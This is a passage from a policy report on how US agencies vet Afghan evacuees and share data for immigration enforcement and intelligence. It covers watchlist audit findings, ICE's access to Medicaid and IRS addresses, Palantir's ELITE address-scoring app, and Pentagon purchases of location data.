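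The Army's analysts realised in August 2021 that screeners were not using all of ABIS, and widened their review to cover every evacuee. By 17 September they had found 31 Afghans already in the United States with derogatory information in ABIS, which might justify refusing them access. By 2 November they had identified 50 people in the country with potentially significant security concerns, a category that includes people whose fingerprints had been found on bombs. The two counts use different criteria, so the second is not simply an update of the first. The 50 were fewer than one in a thousand evacuees, but the analysts had not finished their review.

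The Army's centre then sent its warnings to a broad mailing list and expected the commander of each US base to work out whether the person was living there. Craig Adelman, who runs audits for the DHS inspector general, reports in *Testimony of Craig Adelman* (2026) that about 11,700 evacuees left these bases without resettlement help. He says that DHS lacked contact details for some of them and that its records sometimes listed people as present after they had gone. A warning could therefore reach the right base after the person had left.

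The analysts also depended on a temporary biometric data-sharing agreement with DHS that was due to expire on 27 December 2021. The Pentagon's inspector general urged an extension, and the agreement later ran until June 2022, according to Nextgov's *U.S. May Have Allowed 'Known or Suspected Terrorists' to Go Undetected* (2022).

A second evaluation, DoD OIG's *Evaluation of DoD Support to Other Agencies' Requests for Screening* (2023), found mistakes in the military's own list. It began after two senators passed on a whistleblower's allegations. The Army's centre kept a Biometrically Enabled Watch List, which DHS considered when deciding who could travel onward and apply for parole. Early in the evacuation, analysts removed some Afghans by applying the rules for US persons, wrongly assuming that special visa applicants had the same status. They removed others for reasons not in their procedures,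 and senior analysts did not always check the removals. Some people who belonged on the list may therefore have come off it, and DHS could have cleared them even with full access to the list.

### Missing names and guessed birthdays

Checks against intelligence databases relied mainly on names and dates of birth, which were often unreliable. Some Afghans use a single name, and many do not know their exact birthday. When an evacuee gave their age as 20, an officer would probably enter 1 January 2001. Staff at the overseas transit sites, known as lily pads, sometimes typed details from photographs of handwritten passenger lists. They were also short of time, because Germany, which handled more than 41,000 evacuees, allowed only ten days for each person.

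DHS OIG interviewed more than 130 people and examined 88,977 records in the border agency's main computer system, covering adults and children.

| Problem | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First name unknown | 417 | 0.5% |
| Last name unknown | 242 | 0.3% |
| Born on 1 January | 11,110 | 12.5% |
| Document number invalid or missing | 7,800 | 8.8% |
| Document type recorded as "facilitation document" | 36,400 | 40.9% |

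If birthdays were spread evenly over the year, about 240 people would have been born on 1 January. The last row is the weakest evidence of poor vetting. DHS said the label meant an acceptable document other than a passport, such as a driving licence, but the auditors said CBP could not explain it during the audit.

The auditors also found that 35 people had boarded flights without the "green status" that cleared them to travel. CBP replied that all 35 had that status when they arrived, which does not settle whether they had it when they boarded. A further 1,299 people appeared to have travelled without giving fingerprints. CBP later said it had fingerprinted 1,127 of them at a US airport and 22 after arrival, and that 120 had given prints before leaving the lily pads. It had never enrolled 23, and the other seven were data errors.

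The auditors did not draw a statistical sample because they did not trust the data, so nobody can use the audit to estimate how many clearances were wrong. They confirmed that CBP had paroled two people who posed a risk, one of whom the Taliban had freed from an Afghan prison. An airport officer found derogatory information about the former prisoner, but a supervisor cancelled the referral for a second inspection, as policy allowed. About three weeks later, the FBI obtained further information. DHS maintains that nobody had reported anything against either person before their parole, which is hard to reconcile with what the airport officer found. ICE later removed both from the country.

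### What the FBI's checks caught

*Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Participation* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general, describes two checks that the FBI ran side by side. In the first, the Threat Screening Center reviewed possible watchlist matches from other agencies, as it does for police. Between July 2021 and May 2023, it handled about 3,300 possible matches, some of them repeat checks on the same person, and confirmed matches for 231 people. Of these people, 32 were on a flight to the United States or at its border when their matches came up, and 23 were already in the country. The auditors examined all 55 cases.

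In the second check, the FBI received passenger lists by email and had two hours to reply. Its software flagged a possible match only when two details, usually a name and a date of birth, agreed with a government record. This was a fixed rule, not AI, and it could miss someone whose date of birth was a guess. The check missed 15 of the 55 people even though they were on the watchlist at the time, because other agencies had sent incomplete or incorrect details.

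Fifteen out of 55 is 27%, and the true rate within this group is probably higher because many of the 55 were not yet on the list. But the group isn't typical of all evacuees, since it leaves out anyone the checks stopped overseas. The Threat Screening Center had identified all 15 separately, and the second check also found them when DHS resubmitted their names with better data.

The FBI also kept evacuees' fingerprints to detect whether any were later placed on the watchlist. By December 2023, 27 parolees had been. The Washington Times (2025) combined the two groups and reported 82 people, but one person is in both, so the total is 81.

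Supporters and critics of the evacuation both cited the audit as proof that they were right. *Justice Department Watchdog Confirms Grassley Oversight*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, presented it as confirmation that vetting had failed. *Monday Morning Update* (2025), from AfghanEvac, a group that campaigns for evacuees, told readers that the vetting had worked. The inspector general found that the FBI had followed its procedures in every case, and made no recommendations. These findings are good evidence about what the FBI did once a list had named someone, but they can't show how many people the lists missed.

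### Who could reopen a clearance

Nobody approved an evacuee's clearance as a whole. DHS and military staff approved the passenger lists. At the airport, a CBP officer granted parole under instructions that Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas had issued on 23 August 2021. The FBI could supply information but could not admit or refuse anyone. Afghans who had worked for the US government could also seek a special immigrant visa, a process that Baker (2026) divides into three stages, two run by the State Department and one by US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). In a separate review, DHS OIG (2022) found that even the group coordinating the resettlement lacked clear authority.

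DHS could revoke parole at any time but had made no office responsible for following up. According to Adelman, USCIS would not end someone's parole or start removal proceedings when it refused an application because of derogatory information. No part of DHS tracked when parole expired. The inspector general recommended that DHS give one office this job, and DHS refused.

CBP's National Targeting Center took on some of the work anyway, although most of it lay outside the agency's responsibilities. The center kept checking parolees against new information and reviewed 8,319 of them by hand. DHS OIG's *Questions for the Record for Craig Adelman* (2026) explains why this was enough to close a 2022 recommendation. Auditors picked 25 people, 18 of whom were still eligible for checks, and found that CBP was checking 17 of the 18. CBP said the other person was probably dead. CBP had no formal policy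 for the checks, and the auditors did not ask what ICE had done with the people CBP referred to it. The inspector general promised another audit on that in 2026.

Asylum applications gave officials another chance to catch errors, but little time to do it. Congress required interviews within 45 days, and DHS agreed in a court settlement to decide 90% of cases within 150 days. Newsroom America's *DHS Watchdog Finds 40% Error Rate in Biden-Era Afghan Refugee Asylum Program* (2026) gives DHS's account of the inspector general's latest findings, including missed opportunities to connect applicants' aliases with information that could have disqualified them. The 40% error rate includes documentation errors as well as vetting errors, according to Fox News' *Biden Afghan migrant program hit with 40% vetting failure rate* (2026), so it does not mean that officials should have refused 40% of the applicants.

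### People flagged by mistake

By July 2024, 46 of the 55 people in the FBI audit were off the watchlist. The FBI had investigated some of them and decided they were not threats. Others were removed because the agency that had proposed the name withdrew its information, or because somebody found an error. The public version of the audit does not give the number removed for each reason, and the details of individual cases are classified.

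The FBI opened only an assessment, its lowest level of inquiry, on 31 of the 55, and it closed all 31 assessments. Six others were relatives of someone under investigation. Most of the 55 came off the watchlist, though that does not prove that the original suspicions were unreasonable. Nine people remained on it, four of them because of a known association with suspected terrorists.

The other 176 confirmed matches involved people outside the United States, and the auditors did not examine their cases in the same way. DHS said that anyone who failed the checks stayed abroad. People who failed at a US airport could return to a transit country for more vetting or face removal proceedings. A man in Qatar who was wrongly named on the list might have lost his seat on the plane, with no FBI field office assigned to clear his name. The inspectors mainly looked for people whom officials had wrongly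 let in, so their reports contain much less about people wrongly kept out.

### Reviews after the Washington shooting

In November 2025 a gunman shot two National Guard members in Washington, and the suspect is an Afghan who arrived in the evacuation. USCIS changed its rules within days. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes a policy of 27 November that counts a country's poor vetting information as a "significant negative factor" against its citizens. A missing record, which had usually helped an evacuee get through in 2021, could now count against the same person.

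On 2 December 2025 USCIS froze decisions on a wide range of applications from citizens of 19 countries. It also ordered a review of cases it had already approved for people from those countries who had entered since 20 January 2021, according to Duane Morris' *U.S. Freezes Certain Immigration and Benefit Adjudications for Review* (2025). The freeze later grew to 39 countries. Law360's *Judge Slams Gov't For 'Pretextual' Immigration Filing Pause* reports that a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled in June 2026 that the indefinite hold was unlawful.

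### Would wider sharing have prevented harm?

The 50 people Army analysts identified are the best evidence for sharing data more widely. A full search of ABIS at the lily pads might have stopped some of them from flying, or at least led to interviews before they boarded. Fingerprints were also the most reliable way to identify people whose names and birthdays were uncertain.

But sharing data could not have revealed information that no agency yet had. Of the 55 people in the FBI audit, 29 were added to the watchlist only after the evacuation began, and 21 of those were already in the United States when the match was found. Some may have had older military records that screeners never saw, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they did. In other cases officials had the information and did not act on it, as when the supervisor cancelled the second inspection.

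The public findings do not link any attack to a record that the military had withheld. In October 2024 prosecutors charged Nasir Ahmad Tawhedi, who had entered the United States in September 2021, with plotting an election-day attack for the Islamic State. The Justice Department's auditors put what they learned about his vetting in a classified appendix. Adelman cites the Washington shooting as a reason for renewed concern but does not link it to a missed record.

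He also cites December 2025 testimony by the director of the National Counterterrorism Center that 2,000 Afghans who came in the evacuation had ties to terrorist organisations, a much larger figure than any in the audits. Adelman does not explain what counts as a tie. If it includes relatives and acquaintances, the figure may be consistent with the audits' 81 watchlisted people, but it would then be a poor measure of how many are dangerous.

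### Classified records and AI at the vetting centre

On 5 December 2025, USCIS announced a new vetting centre in Atlanta to review pending applications and re-examine approved ones, giving priority to people from countries that the president had designated as a concern (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *USCIS announces new vetting center*). According to USCIS, the centre would use classified and unclassified information and "state-of-the-art technologies, including artificial intelligence". That phrase could refer to a program that matches different spellings of a name or a language model that summarises a file, and the two make different kinds of errors.

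Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was more specific about a separate system, telling Congress in June 2026 that an AI platform would help clear the backlog of applications from people who arrived in the country as children, according to IANS's *US plans AI push for visa processing* (2026).

A name-matching program could help with the aliases that asylum officers missed, but it could also turn unverified military data into grounds for a civilian decision. A fingerprint on a bomb might belong to the man who built it or to a shopkeeper who once sold him the battery. Automatic matching has already caused trouble at CBP, which entered about 97,300 records of parolees, including variant spellings, in a tool that watches the FBI's crime database for new entries. CBP received more than 195,000 notifications, and the auditors found some that plainly concerned somebody else.

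If the centre's software wrongly flagged a hypothetical 1% of the roughly 72,550 parolees, that would be about 725 people, nine times the number the FBI audit found on the watchlist. In the FBI's 55 cases, false alarms did less lasting damage because investigators looked into each one and most of the names came off the list. A USCIS reviewer could do the same only with the military report behind a flag and time to read it.

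Afghans who worked with American troops have more reason to worry than most other evacuees, because the military probably holds more records on them. Hundreds of them now fear losing their green cards, according to NPR's *They fought for the U.S. in Afghanistan* (2026).

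## Benefit and tax records in immigration enforcement

Troops and border officers took evacuees' fingerprints to find out who was dangerous. ICE, the DHS agency that arrests and deports people, also uses records that people handed over for other reasons, such as getting medical care or paying tax. It mostly looks in them for a current address.

Immigrants without legal status appear in both benefit and tax records. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for emergency treatment regardless of immigration status, and some states use their own money to cover more. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) taxes people who earn money in the country even if they have no legal right to live there, and gives identification numbers to those who can't get a Social Security number. From at least 2013, ICE's policy was not to use Medicaid data for enforcement, according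 to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HHS Blocked From Providing Medicaid Data to ICE* (2025).

### What the Privacy Act leaves open

The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to disclose their records about a person without that person's written consent, with about a dozen exceptions. The most flexible is "routine use", which lets an agency disclose a record for a purpose compatible with the one it was collected for, provided the agency first publishes a notice and allows 30 days for comments. Agencies write these notices themselves, and many of the notices include referrals to law enforcement. Another exception lets an agency give records to a law enforcement body if the head of that body asks in writing and specifies which part of the record is needed and for what activity.

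In 1988 Congress added rules on computer matching because agencies had begun comparing whole databases, such as payrolls with welfare rolls. The agencies involved must sign an agreement that states the match's purpose and legal authority, and a board in each agency must approve it. Officials may not cut anyone's benefits because of a match until they have verified it and given the person a chance to contest it.

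These are good safeguards, but they cover only matches about benefits, debts from benefits, and federal payrolls. They do not cover a match used to find the home of someone ICE wants to deport. The matching rules therefore let a woman contest a match that would cost her $50 in food aid, but not one that leads officers to her home.

Many of the people ICE looks for have no rights under the Act. It protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, as Judge Vince Chhabria noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

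Tax records have much stronger protection, whatever the taxpayer's nationality. Section 6103 of the tax code, which Congress rewrote in 1976 after the Nixon White House sought its opponents' returns, requires the IRS to keep return information secret unless a statute specifically allows disclosure. One provision lets the IRS share information with investigators of non-tax crimes without a judge's order, but only information that didn't come from the taxpayer. The request must be in writing and give the taxpayer's name and address. The IRS may share the information only with officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, who may use it only for that investigation.

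### The order against "information silos"

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". It required agency heads to give designated officials prompt access to all unclassified records, allow agencies to share and combine them, and withdraw internal guidance that hindered this. It also called for federal access to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

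The order applies only as far as the law allows, so it did not repeal the Privacy Act or section 6103. Its stated purpose was to catch waste and fraud, not to find immigrants. Its main effect was probably on officials' habits, because those who refused to hand over a database now needed to cite a statute, whereas before they could often cite agency policy.

### ELITE and its address score

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, is ICE's main supplier of software for combining records. Fortune (2026) describes a $30 million contract through 2027 for ImmigrationOS, a Palantir platform meant to track immigrants' movements. In February 2026, DHS made a purchasing agreement worth up to $1 billion with the company.

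In January 2026, the technology news site 404 Media made public a more specific tool, Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE). The site's article, *‘ELITE’*, drew on internal ICE material, procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony.

The ELITE app shows immigration agents a map with a pin for each potential target, which they can filter by criminal record, location and other categories. Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App* describes how agents can draw a shape on the map to select everyone inside it. Choosing one person opens a dossier with their name, photograph, date of birth, address and the number the government assigns to them as an immigrant.

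A confidence score out of 100 appears beside the address. According to the excerpt that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published, the score depends on the address's source and how recent the data is. The two examples in ICE's user guide are 98.95 and 77.25. The published descriptions don't show whether a trained model or a fixed formula produces the scores, though a formula would be enough for two inputs.

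The score describes the address and doesn't measure how dangerous someone is or whether the government may deport them. Like other confidence scores, it may not be a probability, and neither ICE nor Palantir has published a check of how often addresses with a given score were correct. Yet an officer from ICE's Fugitive Operations unit, testifying about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, seems to have read the score as a probability. The officer said agents would go to a dense area rather than to a house with one pin and perhaps a 10% chance that the target lived there.

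Suppose a woman who is between flats gives a hospital her sister's address. The record is official and recent, so it might score in the nineties. In the invented pickup case, the sheriff's database gave the deputy only the word "military" as the source. ELITE would give officers more detail by showing that the address came from a government agency, but they would still go to the sister's home.

A high score gives an agent no new power to arrest anyone. An immigration officer still needs an administrative warrant, signed by an immigration official, or reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and likely to escape before the officer can get a warrant. The danger is that agents who pick a street because it has many pins will also meet neighbours, relatives and passers-by who have no pin.

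### What the documents support

404 Media later published a version of the guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, so readers can check some of the reporting against it. The evidence for some claims about ELITE is considerably stronger than for others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| ELITE scores addresses by source and age | ICE's user guide |
| Agents use it to choose areas to raid | Sworn testimony from an ICE officer |
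| Palantir supplies it | The tool's full name appears in a $29.9 million agreement with the company |
| It draws on CLEAR, a commercial database from Thomson Reuters | The guide lists "CLEAR", and 404 Media later reported the link |
| It draws on Medicaid addresses | An inference from the guide's reference to the health department |

News reports repeat the last claim most often. The guide names the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees Medicaid, as one source of addresses. Fortune and the digital rights group EFF take this to include Medicaid. They may be right, but HHS also runs the office that places unaccompanied migrant children with sponsors, and that office has addresses too.

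In early 2026, government lawyers told the states that had sued that ICE had not loaded the Medicaid data it received after December 2025 into any system that officers use. That assurance did not cover data ICE received in 2025, or data from other states. Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, is suing ICE for its records on the tools, 404 Media reports in *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*.

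### Medicaid files that ICE could not fully delete

In June 2025, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs Medicaid, secretly sent patients' data to DHS, according to the states that later sued. A formal agreement in July gave ICE direct access to databases with records on more than 78 million people, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* recounts. Officials said the aim was to stop unauthorised immigrants from using Medicaid improperly. But the agreement, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project quotes, promised ICE "identity and location information on aliens identified by ICE".

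Twenty states sued in July 2025, and two more joined later. In August, Judge Chhabria blocked HHS from sharing those states' data with DHS because the agencies had not explained why they abandoned a long-standing policy that patients and hospitals relied on. He saw nothing unlawful in principle about DHS getting data from HHS.

The agencies then wrote down their reasons. Chhabria called the documents "hardly masterpieces" but accepted them in part. From late December 2025, he allowed CMS to give ICE six facts about people who were not lawfully residing in the country: citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. He blocked everything else because the government could not explain what else it wanted. Its lawyers had told him at a hearing that ICE would get data only on non-citizens without permanent residence, but then wrote in a brief that the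 policy did not rule out data on citizens.

CMS broke the new limits within weeks. In January 2026 it sent ICE a file on refugees in Minnesota that included US citizens and, on 7 January, a file on millions of people, many of them in the country legally. The states spent more than two months trying to find out what ICE had received. The California Attorney General's *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) reproduces the answers. Government lawyers wrote in February that ICE was "still trying to wrap its arms around" the difficult cases in the data. They also argued that a green card does not completely settle whether its holder is lawfully present.

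Adlin (2026), in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*, reported that the government agreed at a hearing on 30 April to stop using the states' data for the time being. Chhabria warned that officials could not use the information if they could not be careful enough with it. In late May he suspended the sharing altogether, and ICE was supposed to delete the data it should not have received.

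According to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), the Justice Department admitted in July that CMS had mistakenly sent ICE the January file again while trying to send data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted it and said nobody had used it for enforcement. A day later, a wider search found half a dozen users who still had the original. Alberto Briseno, an ICE section chief, told the court he knew of no more copies but could not be sure the searches had found every version.

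ICE had also passed the file to Palantir over a Microsoft Teams chat. When asked how they knew that contractors had deleted it, officials said the file was gone from the chat. They also produced a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete it. Palantir says it purged the data on the government's instructions, and that its staff use customers' data only to help integrate and analyse it. The filings do not show that the file reached ELITE.

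Chhabria had more power over the data than any official in the earlier cases except the Dutch defence minister, and he used it. But people can only obey an order to delete a file if they know where it is, and ICE had no complete record of the copies. Without an audit trail, even a party that wants to obey the court can't be certain that it has.

The injunction covers only the 22 states that sued, so it protects patients in New Mexico but not in Texas. On 3 September Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (2026). He told both sides to negotiate over two groups with temporary permission to stay: DACA recipients, who came to the country as children, and holders of Temporary Protected Status. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a federal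 judge in New York refused to stop HHS from sharing aid recipients' details with other agencies, including DHS. The non-profit groups that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm.

### 47,289 tax addresses

The IRS signed its own agreement with DHS in April 2025. Several IRS officials quit over it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026). That summer ICE sent the IRS a file of about 1.28 million people and asked for their last known addresses.

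The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that the IRS released an address to ICE if the first name, last name and Social Security number in ICE's file matched a tax record. The IRS did not compare the address ICE had supplied with the one in its records. It required only that ICE's address field contain a five- or nine-digit number, which it accepted as a postcode. This method produced 42,695 of the 47,289 addresses that ICE received. All of them went to one ICE employee.

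On 11 February 2026 the government corrected what it had told three courts. An IRS official, Dottie Romo, disclosed that some of ICE's entries had no street name or number, or read "Unknown Address". She estimated that this affected less than 5% of the people whose addresses the IRS had released, which would be at most about 2,400.

Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in Washington, put the number of violations at approximately 42,695, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*. She counted every case in which the IRS released an address without checking whether ICE had supplied one, while Romo counted only those in which ICE's address was visibly deficient. According to Thomson Reuters' tax news service, the judge wrote that under this system ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" as an address and still received the real one.

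A matching name and Social Security number identify a person fairly well, so most of the addresses probably belong to the people ICE asked about. The address requirement instead makes it harder to ask about a million people at once, since an investigator with a real case usually has some idea where the suspect lives.

Three lawsuits have produced results that look contradictory but mostly aren't, because each asks about a different part of the arrangement.

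| Lawsuit | What it challenges | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* | The agreement as written | Probably lawful, appeals court in Washington, 24 February 2026 |
| *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS* | The way the IRS carried it out | Probably unlawful, same appeals court, 8 September 2026 |
| *Community Economic Development Center v. Bessent* | The use of addresses already released, among other things | A Massachusetts judge barred ICE and DHS from using them on 5 February 2026, and the government appealed |

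In September, judges upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order against further sharing because the IRS had not required an address from ICE and had not limited disclosure to people directly working on each investigation, according to Raymond (2026) in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. At arguments in the Massachusetts case on 7 October, appeals judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax return, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. They do not appear to have ruled yet.

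FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) quotes a warning in the September opinion that the IRS "is now on notice twice over" about its 2025 disclosures. Taxpayers can sue for at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, which would come to nearly $43 million for 42,695 people. The government is not liable if it misread the law in good faith, but after this warning that will be much harder to argue for future disclosures. Wilful disclosure is also a crime, so the person who released the data can be penalised, which was not possible in most of the earlier cases.

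### The government's case for sharing

The government has a good legal argument, and two courts have accepted much of it. Under the immigration statute, any federal agency's information on the identity and location of non-citizens "shall be made available" to immigration authorities on request. A second statute gives the Homeland Security Secretary access to other agencies' information. Judge Chhabria agreed that these laws oblige HHS to share basic details about people in the country unlawfully. He also agreed that neither the Privacy Act nor health privacy rules forbid this, since both allow disclosure for law enforcement.

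ICE adds that non-citizens must usually give the government their address anyway, so those who stay unlawfully have little claim to keep it from ICE. The states responded with evidence from Medicaid officials and health providers, who described immigrant families leaving the programme and avoiding emergency and preventive care over concerns about their data, which also cost hospitals money. In its policy memo, ICE considered the interests of patients and states but gave them little or no weight. That was enough under American administrative law, because judges check whether an agency considered such interests, not whether it balanced them correctly.

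The February ruling in *Centro* accepted the government's reading of section 6103 of the tax code. Under that reading, a taxpayer's address does not count as information that came from the taxpayer for this purpose, so the IRS may release it in answer to a proper request. The government has had less success on what makes a request proper. It told Kollar-Kotelly that an officer can be "personally and directly" engaged in an investigation that begins with a high-level view of agency data. She rejected this argument, which would make the phrase exclude almost nobody. *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing* (Shaw, 2026) summarises an August brief on the Massachusetts appeal, in which the government also argued that the groups suing have no standing.

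When ICE is going to arrest someone, having the right address is better for everyone else on the street. This supports sharing accurate data only on people ICE already has grounds to arrest, and neither the Medicaid file on millions of people nor the 1.28 million requests to the IRS was limited to those people.

Congress could settle most of this by rewriting the statutes. The law on requests for immigrants' locations dates from 1952, when a clerk answered one by looking someone up. Its text applies equally well to a request for a whole database, and judges are reluctant to add limits that Congress left out.

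### The department's own watchdogs

The courts have mostly dealt with the transfer of records, leaving DHS to judge the quality of the resulting scores. DHS's internal checks have been getting weaker.

DHS publishes an inventory of its AI tools. In May 2024 ICE was running about 42, but the inventory listed 23, according to *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare that analyses records released after a lawsuit. The gap may be lawful, since DHS decides for itself which tools are too sensitive to list. The gap is smaller for Customs and Border Protection, which had 62 active tools in the same records and has about 60 on its public list.

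Mackler also describes two tools that score or flag people directly. ICE formerly used the Hurricane Score to predict whether someone it had released under supervision would disappear. One input was how closely ICE was already monitoring the person, so strict monitoring raised the score, which could then justify stricter monitoring. The other tool, Asylum Text Analytics, picks out applications for extra scrutiny. USCIS expanded it nationwide before officials had approved the legally required privacy assessment. Applicants don't learn that the software has flagged them, and an interviewing officer needs special permission to raise the finding, so applicants may never get to explain an innocent coincidence.

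The DHS inspector general found that the department had not done enough to show that its AI systems follow the rules, including by documenting how it tests them for effects on privacy and civil rights. Mackler concludes from this that tests that should have been done before deployment became a formality during it. This goes somewhat further than the finding, since the department could have run the tests without documenting them.

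FedScoop's *DHS-built surveillance apparatus to surge in year ahead, documents show* (2026) counts 24 privacy assessments filed by DHS in 2024, eight in 2025 and none in early 2026. Over the same period, the department was planning hundreds of millions of dollars in surveillance contracts, so the decline may not mean that it had fewer new systems to assess. FedScoop also cites a Wired report that DHS removed privacy officers who had objected to mislabelling records in a way that would have kept them from the public.

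Civil rights oversight is weaker still. In March 2025 DHS announced that it was closing its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigated complaints about the department. After advocacy groups sued, DHS said the office would continue its legally required work, with far fewer staff. *Mission Creep* (Hubbard, 2026), written for the American Immigration Council, an immigrant advocacy group, describes the internal watchdogs as "sidelined or shut down".

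The remaining overseer is the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, whose office began an audit in February 2026 that covers how DHS manages biometrics and personal information. Soon afterwards he wrote to Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work by blocking access to records and systems. In the TALON case, auditors could at least read the reports. Without access to the systems, an inspector could not compare ELITE's scores with what officers found at the door, and so could not tell whether a score of 98.95 is reliable.

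### Does military data feed these systems?

There is no public evidence that ELITE uses military data. The ELITE guide lists HHS, USCIS and CLEAR as sources, and none of the court filings describes Defense Department staff handling the Medicaid or tax files. The guide's list may be incomplete, so military data can't be ruled out. ICE's facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, uses more than 200 million images from databases at DHS, the FBI and the State Department, according to Hubbard.

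DHS exchanges fingerprints with the military, as it did when vetting Afghan evacuees, and ICE has sought local police data through fusion centres. Neither channel has any documented connection to the address scores. Palantir sells software to both the Pentagon and ICE, but that does not mean the two agencies pool their data, and Palantir says each customer controls its own.

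## Bought data and language models at the Pentagon

ICE got its Medicaid and tax records under statutes, so judges could read those statutes and stop some of the transfers. The Pentagon buys some of its data on Americans. Officials call such data commercially available information, and it includes records of where phones have been. Agencies say they need no warrant to buy it, and the people in the data don't hear about the sale.

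In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to run AI from eight companies on its classified networks, where analysts could use language models to search and combine the data it has bought and intercepted. Another company, Anthropic, had refused to drop a contract term against mass surveillance of Americans. The resulting dispute has become the main test of whether a supplier can set such a limit.

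### From a phone app to an analyst

In an invented example, a nurse in Toledo, Ohio, installs an app that tells her when to pray. The times depend on where she is, so she lets the app read her location. The app's maker sells the coordinates to a data broker, who combines them with coordinates from other apps and sells an intelligence office access to the data. Her entries carry a code for the phone instead of her name. But they show the phone at one address at night and at one hospital during her working days, and she is probably the only person who lives at that address and works at that hospital.

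The office may never learn which app a coordinate came from, or what the user thought she was agreeing to when she tapped "allow". In that case, that information is lost before any government rule applies.

In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a Just Security article by a Brennan Center author who wants tighter limits on surveillance, collects this and other cases. In 2021 the *New York Times* reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency received phone location data from commercial sources, including data on devices in the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes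 people's browsing history and the contents of their messages.

The Defense Department acknowledges that it buys this kind of data, but it has not disclosed how much and has justified the purchases only in general terms. Almost everything publicly known about them comes from journalists and members of Congress. The list of known purchases is therefore probably incomplete, and it doesn't show what analysts did with the data.

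### Why a purchase needs no warrant

American courts traditionally gave people no Fourth Amendment protection for records held by a third party, such as a bank or a phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court departed from that rule, holding that police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of records from its phone towers, because such records show in detail where a person has been. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended this to shorter periods, reasoning that even a brief location history can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally.

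Agencies read both rulings as covering only disclosure that the government compels. On this view, a broker's voluntary sale of data involves no search. The position has some logic. Advertisers buy the same data, a hostile intelligence service could probably get it too, and it would be odd to bar only American analysts from using it. But the Court's reasoning depended on how much a location history reveals, and the nurse's movements reveal just as much when the government buys the data.

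Neither case involved a purchase, and the nurse would struggle to bring one that did. She doesn't know about the sale, and after *Laird v. Tatum* she could not sue merely out of fear of it. Congress could settle the matter. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which the fusion centres' spokesman opposes, passed the House in 2024 with bipartisan support, but the Senate did not take it up.

That leaves the intelligence agencies' own rules, set out in a 2024 policy framework on commercially available information. The framework calls for extra protection of "sensitive" data sets. A data set counts as sensitive if it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personally identifiable information, or more than a minimal volume of data on their activities that shows a "pattern of life" over an extended period. Phone location data is the most obvious candidate, but the framework does not name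 it. Each agency decides what counts as "substantial" or as a "pattern of life".

An office that buys one month of phone locations for Toledo could reason that the data hold little identifiable information, because they contain codes and no names, and that a month is not an extended period. If it did decide that the data were sensitive, it would choose which controls to apply from a list that includes restricted access, written justification and the removal of Americans' details. The framework loosely limits purpose, but the buyer interprets the limit. It also does not cover language models, which make it much easier to attach a name to a code.

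### Interception without a target

Bought data is only part of what the Pentagon holds on Americans. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most American intelligence work that falls outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Defense Department's procedures under the order authorise a wide range of defence-related foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, including collecting information on foreign governments, organisations and individuals, among them terrorists and drug traffickers. Some of this information may also go to immigration vetting.

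Unlike Section 702, which requires a foreign target, the executive order allows collection without a target when technical or operational considerations make that necessary. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, a companion article by the same author, gives the example of SOMALGET, an NSA programme that recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept each one for 30 days. An American who phoned a hotel receptionist's mobile in Nassau would have been recorded.

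No court supervises these programmes, Congress rarely debates them, and the government publishes no yearly figures like those for Section 702. The article's author considers it almost certain that they collect far more than Section 702 does. That is plausible, since bulk collection takes in everyone, but no public figure exists to check it.

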